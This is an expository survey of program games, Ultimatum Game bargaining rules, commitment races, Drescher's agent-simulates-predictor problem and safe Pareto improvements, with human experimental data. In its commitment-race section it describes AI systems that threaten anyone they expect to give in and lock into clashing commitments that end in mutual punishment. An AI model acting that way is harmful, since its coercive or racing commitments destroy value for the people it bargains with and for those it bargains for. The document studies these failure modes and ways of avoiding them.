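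Programs that don't compare texts can also support very different splits. Suppose the Proposer's program runs the Responder's program on every possible offer and makes the offer that earns the Proposer the most. The Responder's best reply is a program that accepts only $9 or more, and these two programs form an equilibrium. Another equilibrium pairs a Proposer's program that always offers $1 with a Responder's program that accepts every positive offer. In both equilibria, the player who gets $9 has submitted a program that ignores the opponent's code. If both players submit the programs that ignore the opponent's code, the Proposer offers $1, the Responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

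### Two updateless players

People sometimes summarise LDT as doing what you would have committed to doing. This rule gives no answer when both players are updateless. The Responder would have committed to rejecting anything below $9, and the Proposer would have committed to offering $1 whatever the Responder did. Each commitment works only if the other player adapts to it, and neither player can commit first, because each decides by reasoning about the other.

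Giving in to whoever seems to have committed first doesn't solve the problem either, because it starts a commitment race. Yudkowsky imagines players who can rewrite their own code. If the Proposer would offer $9 to a Responder who had rewritten herself to accept nothing less, she has good reason to rewrite herself that way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* likewise says that each side is drawn to demand nearly everything, and to do so in a way that the other's decision can't influence.

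*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* argues that the players should settle on an even split, because each might have been in the other's role and can expect the other to have made the same commitments, so an extreme demand would meet an equally extreme one. But this argument shows only that their commitments should be compatible. If both adopt the policy "offer $s as Proposer, and accept $s or more as Responder", a player equally likely to be in either role gets $(10 − s) half the time and $s the other half, which averages $5 for every value of s. An even split would be better on average if each extra dollar were worth less to a player than the one before, but in this game the payoffs are the dollars themselves.

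In reply to a similar objection, the post's author said that an even split is a Schelling point, a solution that people pick without communicating because it stands out. That may well be true, but it depends on what the players notice and doesn't follow from their decision theory. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had derived a solution from first principles in any plausible formal system.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

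Yudkowsky's informal proposal begins with a Responder who considers $5 her fair share. She might get this figure from the Shapley value, under which each player receives the average amount they add to the total across all possible orders of joining. The player who joins first adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player averages $5.

She could reject everything below $5, but then a small disagreement would be as costly as a large one. If the players could divide the money to the cent and the Proposer thought $4.99 was fair, both would get nothing. If she always accepted slightly less than $5, however, a Proposer who could predict this would always offer slightly less. So she accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

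p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The Proposer keeps 10 − q if she accepts, so his expected gain is

(10 − q) × p = 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01.

If the exponent in her rule were exactly 1, he would expect $5 from every offer up to $5 and would have no reason to prefer a fair one. With the extra 0.01, his expected gain falls slightly as he offers less.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss |
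|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 0.832 | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 0.712 | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 0.622 | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 0.552 | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The rule lets players who honestly disagree about fairness reach a deal most of the time, without giving a Proposer any reason to exaggerate the share he considers fair. When offered $4, the Responder gets $3.33 on average, whereas she would get nothing under a strict $5 minimum. However, the players sometimes lose the whole $10. The Responder bears nearly all of this loss, since an offer of $4 rather than $5 costs her $1.67 on average and costs the Proposer about one cent.

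Such a small penalty works only if the Proposer is sure that he is facing this rule. Suppose some Responders are "doves" who accept $3 offers 90% of the time, so that offering them $3 earns a Proposer $6.30 on average. If the rest follow the rule and the Proposer can't tell them apart, he does better by offering $3 than $5 once doves make up about 1.3% of the population. A harsher rule deters $3 offers even when there are more doves. In Yudkowsky's example, the other Responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which earns the Proposer $4.90 on average, so doves have to make up more than one in fourteen Responders before $3 is the better offer.

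The Proposer needs a similar rule, or Responders would gain by demanding $9. Faced with a Responder who accepts nothing less, he can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. She then expects $4.50, less than the $5 she could have accepted. He can raise the probability of offering $9 to about 55% before she gains by demanding it. Yudkowsky applies this to opponents who were designed or who designed themselves, but not to nature. A farmer shouldn't refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't increase the yield.

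The fair share is an input to the rule. A Responder who thinks she deserves $8 can replace the 5 in the formula with 2, the amount this leaves for the Proposer. He then expects $2 if he offers $8 and slightly less if he offers $5, so his best offer is $8. As a commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* observed, a Responder can make any offer short of the whole amount the Proposer's best choice by picking a suitable rejection rule. The rule gives players a way to handle disagreements about fairness, but they need some other reason to think $5 is fair.

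### An earlier version and a rival

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that you accept a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under one you consider fair. Its example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between players who know each other's code. Full cooperation gives each player 12 points, and full defection gives each 8. Suppose your opponent will cooperate only on terms that give you 9 and him 14. You should refuse, because a player known to accept such terms will be offered nothing better. But if he sincerely believes that a fair outcome would give you 11 and him 13, you can accept one that gives you 10 and him 11. He gets less than the 12 he would have got under your idea of fairness, so he hasn't gained by having a different one.

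In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each player get what the other thinks that player's fair share is. If the Responder thinks that $5 each is fair, and the Proposer thinks that he should get $6 and she should get $4, then he gets $5 and she gets $4. Together they lose only $1, compared with $1.68 under the probabilistic rule. But a Responder can't impose this in the Ultimatum Game, because rejecting an offer destroys her share as well as his. Another commenter objected that under this scheme a player's own payoff doesn't depend on how much he leaves for the other, so he has no reason not to be spiteful. Even a small penalty for unfairness gives him a reason to leave the other player a fair share.

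*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, so this version also assumes a standard of fairness.

### Why an efficient rule can reward lying

Yudkowsky accepts some waste partly because of a theorem of Armstrong's about bargaining rules. A bargaining rule takes the players' stated values for each option and picks an option, or a lottery over several. *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that if such a rule always picks a Pareto-efficient outcome and treats the players alike when their positions are symmetric, one of them can sometimes gain by lying about their values.

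In the proof, each pair of numbers gives an option's value to Row and then to Column.

1. Suppose the options are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). The only outcome that is both efficient and symmetric is (0.95, 0.95), so the rule picks it.
2. Column now claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to him, so it looks like (0.95, 0.4). If the rule responds with a lottery between this option and (0, 1), Column really gets more than 0.95, and his lie has paid. To prevent this, the rule must pick (0.95, 0.4), (1, 0) or a lottery between them.
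3. Suppose instead that the true options are (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The rule picks (0.55, 0.55).
4. Row now claims that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to her and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The stated values are exactly the same as in step 2, so the rule must respond in the same way. What looks like (0.95, 0.4) is really (0.6, 0.4), so Row gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55, and her lie has paid.

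A rule can avoid the problem by giving up efficiency. For example, the players could toss a coin and let the winner choose. Nobody then gains by lying, but in step 1 the winner would choose the option worth 1 to her and 0 to the other player, so each would get 0.5 on average instead of 0.95. In the Ultimatum Game, having an exaggerated idea of one's fair share corresponds to lying. The probabilistic rule for that game also gives up efficiency, but only when the players disagree.

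The proof shows that lying sometimes benefits the liar, but not by how much. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, finds that under several well-known bargaining rules, a player who knows the other's preferences can get any single option that both prefer to no deal by claiming that every other option is worse for him than no deal. In the $10 game, a Proposer could claim that he would rather have nothing than accept any division except $9 for himself and $1 for the Responder. If both players lie like this, they may reach no deal.

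Players who can read each other's code may be able to detect a false claim about preferences. But if a player or its designer had changed the player's preferences to get a better deal, the claim would be true. A commenter on the same post doubts that anyone could distinguish such a player from one that always had those preferences.

### Threats

Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applies the probabilistic rule to other games. In its version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. Samin treats this as the fair outcome.

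Suppose Column commits himself to going straight. If Row swerves with probability p, Column's expected payoff is 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than 2 if p is below about 0.971. Samin therefore recommends that Row swerve 97% of the time. Column then expects 1.85, so his threat leaves him worse off, while Row loses about 4 on average instead of the 100 she would lose by never giving in. If she knows nothing about how much a threat benefits the person making it, Samin advises her not to give in.

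One commenter objected that the threatener faces the same problem as the target. Row wants to adopt a policy that rewards Column for not threatening her, and to keep to it whatever he does. Column has the same reason to adopt a policy of threatening her whatever she does, in the hope that she will adapt, so updatelessness alone doesn't favour either of them. Another commenter asked whether anyone could derive Samin's outcomes from a formal version of LDT, and a third recalled hearing Yudkowsky describe this as an open problem.

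The rule also assumes that a rejection is final. If the Proposer can try again, he can start with an offer of $1, which the Responder accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if she rejects it. He then expects about $7 and she expects about $3. She can prevent this by refusing to negotiate after her first rejection. But another commenter noted that she would then also lose deals in which the other side had a good reason to improve its offer, such as new information about the goods' value.

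### How people play

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiments with the Ultimatum Game in 1982. They and many later researchers found that an even split was the most common offer and that Responders often rejected low offers. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Proposers typically offer 40–50% of the money. Responders almost always accept such offers but reject most offers below 20%.

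Two studies of students give acceptance rates for particular offers. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015), 306 American students each responded to 20 offers for splitting $10. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011), 403 students in Belgium each responded to ten offers for splitting €10. In both studies, the researchers chose the offers and paid only some participants according to their decisions. The last column uses Calvillo and Burgeno's rates.

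| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule | Calvillo and Burgeno | De Neys and colleagues | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 98% | $4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 79% | Not tested | $4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 45% | $3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | 17% | $2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 11% | $1.80 |

The Proposer does best by offering half, as under Yudkowsky's rule, and loses very little by offering $4. But people punish lower offers much more heavily than the rule does. Yudkowsky suggests that they give the Proposer roughly as much, on average, as he offered them. This could make sense in a population with many doves, where a gentle penalty wouldn't deter low offers.

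The pattern is different among people who scored highly on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether a person resists an intuitive but wrong answer. Yudkowsky estimates from Calvillo and Burgeno's graph that this group accepted about 92% of $4 offers. A Proposer who offered them $4 would expect $5.52, more than he could get by offering $5. De Neys and colleagues also found that people with better scores accepted more unfair offers. The most reflective people are therefore the ones a Proposer could exploit, whereas one would expect them to do best if people rejected offers because they had worked out the best policy to be known for.

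People's ideas of fairness also depend on how they got their roles. Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, and participants paid about twice as much to be the Proposer as to be the Responder. Hardly any Proposers then offered half, and most offers were around a third. The "fair" share in Yudkowsky's rule would therefore have to depend on how the roles were assigned.

### Forced offers and fairness preferences

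The best evidence that people respond to the other player's decision, and not only to the money, comes from experiments that limited what the Proposer could offer. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports that Responders rejected an offer of $2 out of $10 more often when the Proposer could have offered half than when his only alternative was to offer even less. An updateless Responder would make the same distinction, because being known to reject $2 can raise the offer only if the Proposer is able to offer more.

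Economists' usual explanation for rejections is that people care about inequality. Under the theory that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a Responder who accepts an offer q below $5 values the result at

q − α × (10 − 2q),

where 10 − 2q is how much more the Proposer gets and α measures how much she minds. She values rejection at zero, so she accepts if q is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). If α is 2/3, for example, this comes to $2.86, so she rejects $2 and accepts $3. She needs no knowledge of the Proposer's procedure and makes no threat that she would regret carrying out. She simply prefers nothing to a very unequal split.

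But this theory implies that the Responder treats every offer of $2 alike, and Falk and colleagues found that Responders don't. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) describes two more results that the theory doesn't explain. Responders rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. And in a version where the Proposer kept his share even if the Responder rejected the offer and lost hers, some people still rejected unfair offers, although this made the outcome more unequal.

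The computer result fits an updateless policy as well as the forced offers do, since a computer that chooses at random won't offer more to a Responder who is known to refuse. The other result doesn't fit, because a Proposer who loses nothing when the Responder rejects his offer has no reason to raise it, so an updateless Responder would take the money. Anger explains the refusals better. Yudkowsky's rule also fails to predict that people would turn down generous offers, but according to CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, Responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half the money. They may have disliked inequality even in their own favour, or wanted to avoid owing a large debt of gratitude.

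### How refusal could evolve

Yudkowsky suggests that people may have evolved a tendency to behave as if others knew their procedures, though he doesn't claim that they calculate an LDT policy. Akdeniz and van Veelen review models that test whether this tendency could have evolved.

In the simplest models, Responders inherit a minimum acceptable offer that Proposers can't see. A Responder who refuses a low offer loses money and gets nothing in return, so natural selection favours those who accept every positive amount. Proposers then evolve to offer as little as possible, as a CDT Proposer does against a CDT Responder.

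Mistakes and mutations can raise offers. Refusing a tiny offer costs the Responder very little, so selection removes refusals slowly, while a Proposer whose low offer is refused loses almost the whole amount. Models by John Gale and colleagues (1995) and David Rand and colleagues (2013) use this difference to explain why offers stay above the minimum. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that when selection is strong enough for the genetic version to make predictions, that version needs unreasonably high mutation rates to match experimental offers. In the cultural version, people copy successful behaviour and sometimes fail to notice that refusing loses them money, but participants in experiments know that it does.

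If Proposers can see each Responder's minimum, the result reverses. A Proposer who wants to keep as much as possible offers exactly that minimum, so Responders with higher minimums get more, and selection drives the minimum up towards the whole amount. This is the evolutionary counterpart of the $9 offer to an updateless Responder. In a 2000 model, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund found that higher minimums and higher offers evolve when Proposers can learn about Responders' past decisions. They attributed this to reputation. Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to say that the Responder benefits from being committed to refusing low offers, and that reputation is one way for Proposers to learn of that commitment.

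Neither extreme matches the near-even splits that people usually propose. If Proposers can partly detect a Responder's commitment, a Responder who only appears committed does best, because she gets good offers and never has to turn down money. As pretenders spread, Proposers have less reason to believe signs of commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a never-ending struggle between Proposers, committed Responders and pretenders, which doesn't single out any particular split.

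Some evidence suggests that people can partly predict each other in this way. In a 2018 experiment, participants looked at photographs of players taken before a simplified Ultimatum Game and guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. In a 2003 experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, Responders demanded more when future Proposers could see their decisions, so some of them were building a reputation. But they also rejected low offers when nobody would find out. An updateless Responder would reject a low offer in private only if she thought Proposers could predict her anyway, whereas a Responder with an inherited dislike of unfair offers would reject it regardless.

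## Choosing among many equilibria and avoiding failed bargains

The folk theorem describes the outcomes that designers could sustain, but it doesn't help them choose the same one. Suppose one designer in the Ultimatum Game submits the text-comparing program that gives the Responder $5, and the other submits the version that gives her $6. They disagree by only a dollar, but both get nothing because their programs' texts don't match.

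Programs that don't compare texts can fail in the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Each assistant picks one of three time slots, and the owners meet only if the assistants pick the same one.

| | Column: slot 1 | Column: slot 2 | Column: slot 3 |
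|---|---|---|---|
| Row: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Row's favourite equilibrium, both programs always name slot 1, and in Column's, both always name slot 2. If each player submits the program from their own favourite equilibrium, the programs name different slots and both players get 0.

Reasonable players can both insist on their preferred slots. Suppose Row thinks that Column will submit either "always slot 2" or a flexible program, which names slot 1 if Row's program is "always slot 1" and otherwise names slot 2. The flexible program appeals to Column because it gives way only to an opponent who won't. Row gets 3 against the flexible program if she submits "always slot 1" and at most 1 if she submits anything else. She gets 0 against "always slot 2" if she insists on slot 1 and 1 if she gives way. She therefore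 does best to insist if she thinks the probability of the flexible program is above one third. If Column reasons the same way about her, both insist and get 0.

This couldn't happen in a Nash equilibrium, because neither program is a best response to the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player does what is best according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong.

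The designers could try to agree on something better beforehand. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both know they would otherwise defect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that it is harder in Chicken. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would lose by agreeing. Each driver also has a reason to claim this expectation, whether or not they hold it.

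### Commitment races

A player who expects the other to adapt has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this affects "consequentialists", meaning players who consider only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the situation arose. Such players threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

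Being able to learn about the other player can therefore be a disadvantage. In the version of Chicken described earlier, Row gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing if Column goes straight. If she reads Column's program and finds that it always goes straight, she swerves. Column can foresee this, so he has a reason to submit that program. If he knew that she couldn't read it, or would ignore what she read, his commitment couldn't make her swerve.

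In Kokotajlo's sense, a player commits "first" if she commits before learning what the other has committed to, and the other learns of her commitment before choosing. "First" doesn't refer to clock time. Both players can also commit without knowing what the other has done, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels.

His main example is two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. Suppose Row and Column are dividing $10, and Column has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. Here that fraction is two thirds, so Row gets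 $6.67 and Column gets $3.33. If each player has committed to the solution that favours them, their claims add up to $11.67, and each must punish the other.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent players may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early leads them to choose before they have thought enough. Both would benefit if both waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

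### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem shows that knowledge can be a disadvantage even without threats. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

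In Drescher's version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code. The agent can run the predictor's entire program and learn the prediction.

1. Suppose the agent runs the predictor's program before choosing. It then knows whether the closed box is full.
2. Either way, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more, so it takes both.
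3. The predictor can work this out from the agent's code without running it, and so leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent that couldn't run the predictor's program might have reasoned that an accurate prediction would match its own choice. It would then have taken only the closed box and got $1 million.

The powerful agent could do equally well if it had a policy of taking only the closed box whatever its simulation showed. The agent learns the prediction by calculation rather than observation, so the updatelessness described earlier is not enough. It must also be updateless about the results of its own calculations. It then has to decide how much to calculate before settling on a policy. It may choose a foolish policy if it calculates too little, but with too much calculation it may find out what the predictor did before it has chosen.

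### Would rational players race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that a commitment race requires somebody who gives in to commitments. Under his probabilistic rejection rule, a player who demanded $6 out of $10 would earn, on average, slightly less than the $5 Yudkowsky considers fair, however early they made the demand. He is especially suspicious of reasoning that makes the player with less computing power the winner.

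Kokotajlo largely agrees. A player who accepts a worse outcome to punish unfair demands is not a consequentialist in his sense. He expects truly rational players to handle these conflicts well, but he is less confident that actual AI systems will be such players, since standard theories of rationality recommend the best response to whatever the other player has done.

Yudkowsky's reply doesn't resolve the difficulty mentioned earlier with threats. The player who demands $6 may also have adopted a policy that she will keep to no matter what he does. Refusing ensures that she doesn't profit from him, but both still lose money whenever he refuses. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He thinks players may just try to win these races as cleverly as they can, perhaps while also trading and cooperating.

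*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem by refusing to simulate its opponent until it had committed to a fair demand. Within days, the author added a warning that the argument might have a fatal flaw. A player could gain by making an exception for opponents who had committed to an extreme demand without foreseeing the exception. The exception wouldn't encourage these opponents, who by definition didn't know about it, but it would let their extreme demands succeed.

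Updatelessness moves the problem to the player's initial beliefs. An updateless player doesn't have to avoid learning about her opponent, because she decides in advance which information will affect her actions, but she may decide badly. In the scheduling example, an updateless Row chooses "always slot 1" if she thinks Column is more than one-third likely to submit the flexible program. If Column has similar beliefs about her, he chooses "always slot 2", and neither reconsiders after reading the other's code.

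Kokotajlo suggests some reasons for optimism. The more players refuse unfair demands, the less anyone gains by making them. A player can also put off thinking about particular opponents until she has worked out a good general approach to bargaining.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't settle which of them will get their way may still be able to make a failed bargain less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so sending an army strictly dominates not sending one. If both send armies and both demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

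The countries can instead instruct their delegates to send no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates are told to use | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
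| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For the delegates, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves nobody worse off however the delegates would have played the original game.

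The countries don't need to estimate the probability of war. For example, if the delegates would have played the symmetric equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, so the probability of war would have been 1/16. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if war would have been more likely.

Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise either country could gain by secretly sending an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that players can do this with programs that form a program equilibrium.

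The argument assumes that delegates ignore strictly dominated options and play games with the same structure in the same way. Their play could change if they cared about their countries' real payoffs instead of the payoffs in their instructions. Since an unarmed clash does no real harm, Aliceland's delegate might demand the desert when she would previously have held back. If Bobbesia's delegate still held back, Bobbesia would get 0 instead of 1.

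A player with a surrogate goal cares about something otherwise unimportant, so that an opponent will threaten that instead of something that matters. Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

### Payments and outside bets

Recent work extends the idea to other kinds of agreement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which game others will play. Whether Alice and Bob would rather play Chicken or receive a guaranteed $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken, but it is sometimes possible to show that one game is better than another without predicting how people will play either. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards, which avoids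 having to verify a delegate's actual goals.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use "token games", in which the players commit to how they will act on each combination of announcements, then announce moves that have no effect by themselves. In their version of Chicken, Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would normally never concede, because swerving is always better. But the players can use this option to create a larger total payoff and share it.

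| Announced moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only Player 1 announces "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to Player 2, so the payoffs are 5 and 3.

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the differences between payoffs stay in proportion and the players have the same reasons for choosing each move as before. The need to keep these proportions is also why they don't agree to avoid crashes altogether. If both announce "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash. A milder outcome would then be better for both, but expecting it would make them more willing to announce "dare".

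The players can avoid even this crash by involving an outsider. In the same game without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 6. They commit to playing one of these outcomes whatever they announce. If both announce "dare", they pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. They sell the right to this payment in advance.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, so an outsider who expects this should pay up to 2/3. At that price, the players split the money and each gains 1/3, whatever they announce. Only the outsider needs to estimate how the players will play. The scheme requires that the outsider can't influence the players' announcements and that the players don't learn the price until after announcing, since it might change their beliefs about each other.

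In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements much more common. But payments tended to make it harder to choose among them, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to this second problem. In their model, the players can assign probabilities to what their delegates will do, which Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed they couldn't. Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff. Players can add a renegotiation step to any program they would otherwise have submitted, and that original program is then called the "default".

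```
Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent is not a renegotiator:
        do what my default does against opponent
    else:
        x = the outcome if both defaults play each other
        S = the outcomes that both programs accept instead of x
        if S is empty:
            play my part of x
        else:
            play my part of the outcome that a shared rule picks from S
```

A program may accept only outcomes that are at least as good as x for both players. The shared rule must pick an outcome from S such that no other outcome in S is better for one player without being worse for the other. If the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the rule's previous choice, the new choice also can't be worse for either of them.

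In the scheduling example, suppose each player's default chooses that player's preferred slot, so x gives each player 0. Row can accept every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. The programs can randomise together to produce the payoffs in between. Column can accept every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and himself between 1 and 3. The only outcome in both sets gives each player 1, so they meet in slot 3.

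Row risks little by accepting these outcomes, because Column gets at least 1 in every efficient outcome, including Row's favourite. Row can still hold out for a payoff of 3 if Column is willing to give it to her. But the outcomes Row accepts must depend on Column's program. If she accepted 1 each from every program, the shared rule might pick that outcome against a Column who would otherwise have agreed to something better for Row.

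The result requires two assumptions about the players' beliefs.

- **Nobody punishes renegotiation.** If a program doesn't renegotiate, it treats a renegotiator exactly as it would treat that renegotiator's default.
- **Nobody punishes these extra concessions.** If Row adds the outcomes described above to those she accepts, Column may respond by accepting some of them too, but makes no other change.

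DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, each player can add the extra outcomes without lowering their expected payoff. If both do so, each gets at least the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. Predicting that players will add these outcomes requires the further assumption that they choose to accept more outcomes when doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff.

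The value of this guarantee depends on the game.

| Game | Guaranteed payoff for each player |
|---|---|
| Scheduling example | 1 |
| Chicken, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 |
| Ultimatum Game | $0 |

In Chicken, it protects both drivers from the crash. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the outcome where one player cooperates alone is efficient but gives that player 0, and anyone can get at least 1 by defecting. It also doesn't help in the Ultimatum Game, where giving all $10 to one player is efficient.

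The players may refuse to concede more than this. Suppose Row also accepted an outcome that gave both players 1.5. A Column who had been willing to accept 1 would now have a reason to hold out for 1.5, so Row could lose her chance of getting 3.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if every round must improve both players' payoffs. Suppose each player expects the other to offer them more and more, ending with an offer of almost everything. Each then makes only tiny concessions while waiting for that last offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, there are beliefs under which the players end up only slightly above the guaranteed payoffs.

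The model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and can recognise each other's renegotiation programs. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) warns that AI systems or the people directing them might make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, or weaken others' reasons to agree to them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes planned tests to find AI models that behave or reason in these ways.

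### Selection in a population

Even if no designer can work out which equilibrium to aim for, a population may settle on one as people copy successful programs. Duclaux and colleagues study this process for eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. The programs are bounded FairBot, CupodBot, two that ignore their opponents, and four that simulate how their opponents treat other programs.

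They first listed the equilibria between two players who can each randomize among the eight programs. They found 21 "extreme" equilibria, which can be mixed to construct all the others. The extreme equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
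| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose bounded FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The only other programs they use are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. If these two were too common, a player would gain by switching to a different program. A program that always defects gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it would average more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if CooperateBot's share were above 2/3. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against bounded FairBot. For neither program to average more than 2, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can together have a share of at most 8/9.

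Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share grows if it earns more than the population's average. They drew 1,000 random starting populations, and all reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, bounded FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived. Bounded FairBot was the only program to survive in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

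Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with other sets of programs.

| Programs | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven (without CupodBot) | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten (adding two "trolls") | 97.5% |
| Twelve (also adding CIMCIC and DIMDID) | 100% |

One of the trolls is CupodTrollBot, described earlier. The other defects only against bounded FairBot, so it cooperates with programs that always defect and helps them spread. Once bounded FairBot is rare among defectors, it earns a positive payoff only when it meets another copy of itself, so it recovers very slowly. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, every program was still defecting at the end of the longest simulation. Adding CIMCIC restored full cooperation, because it reciprocates as bounded FairBot does but the second troll doesn't defect against it.

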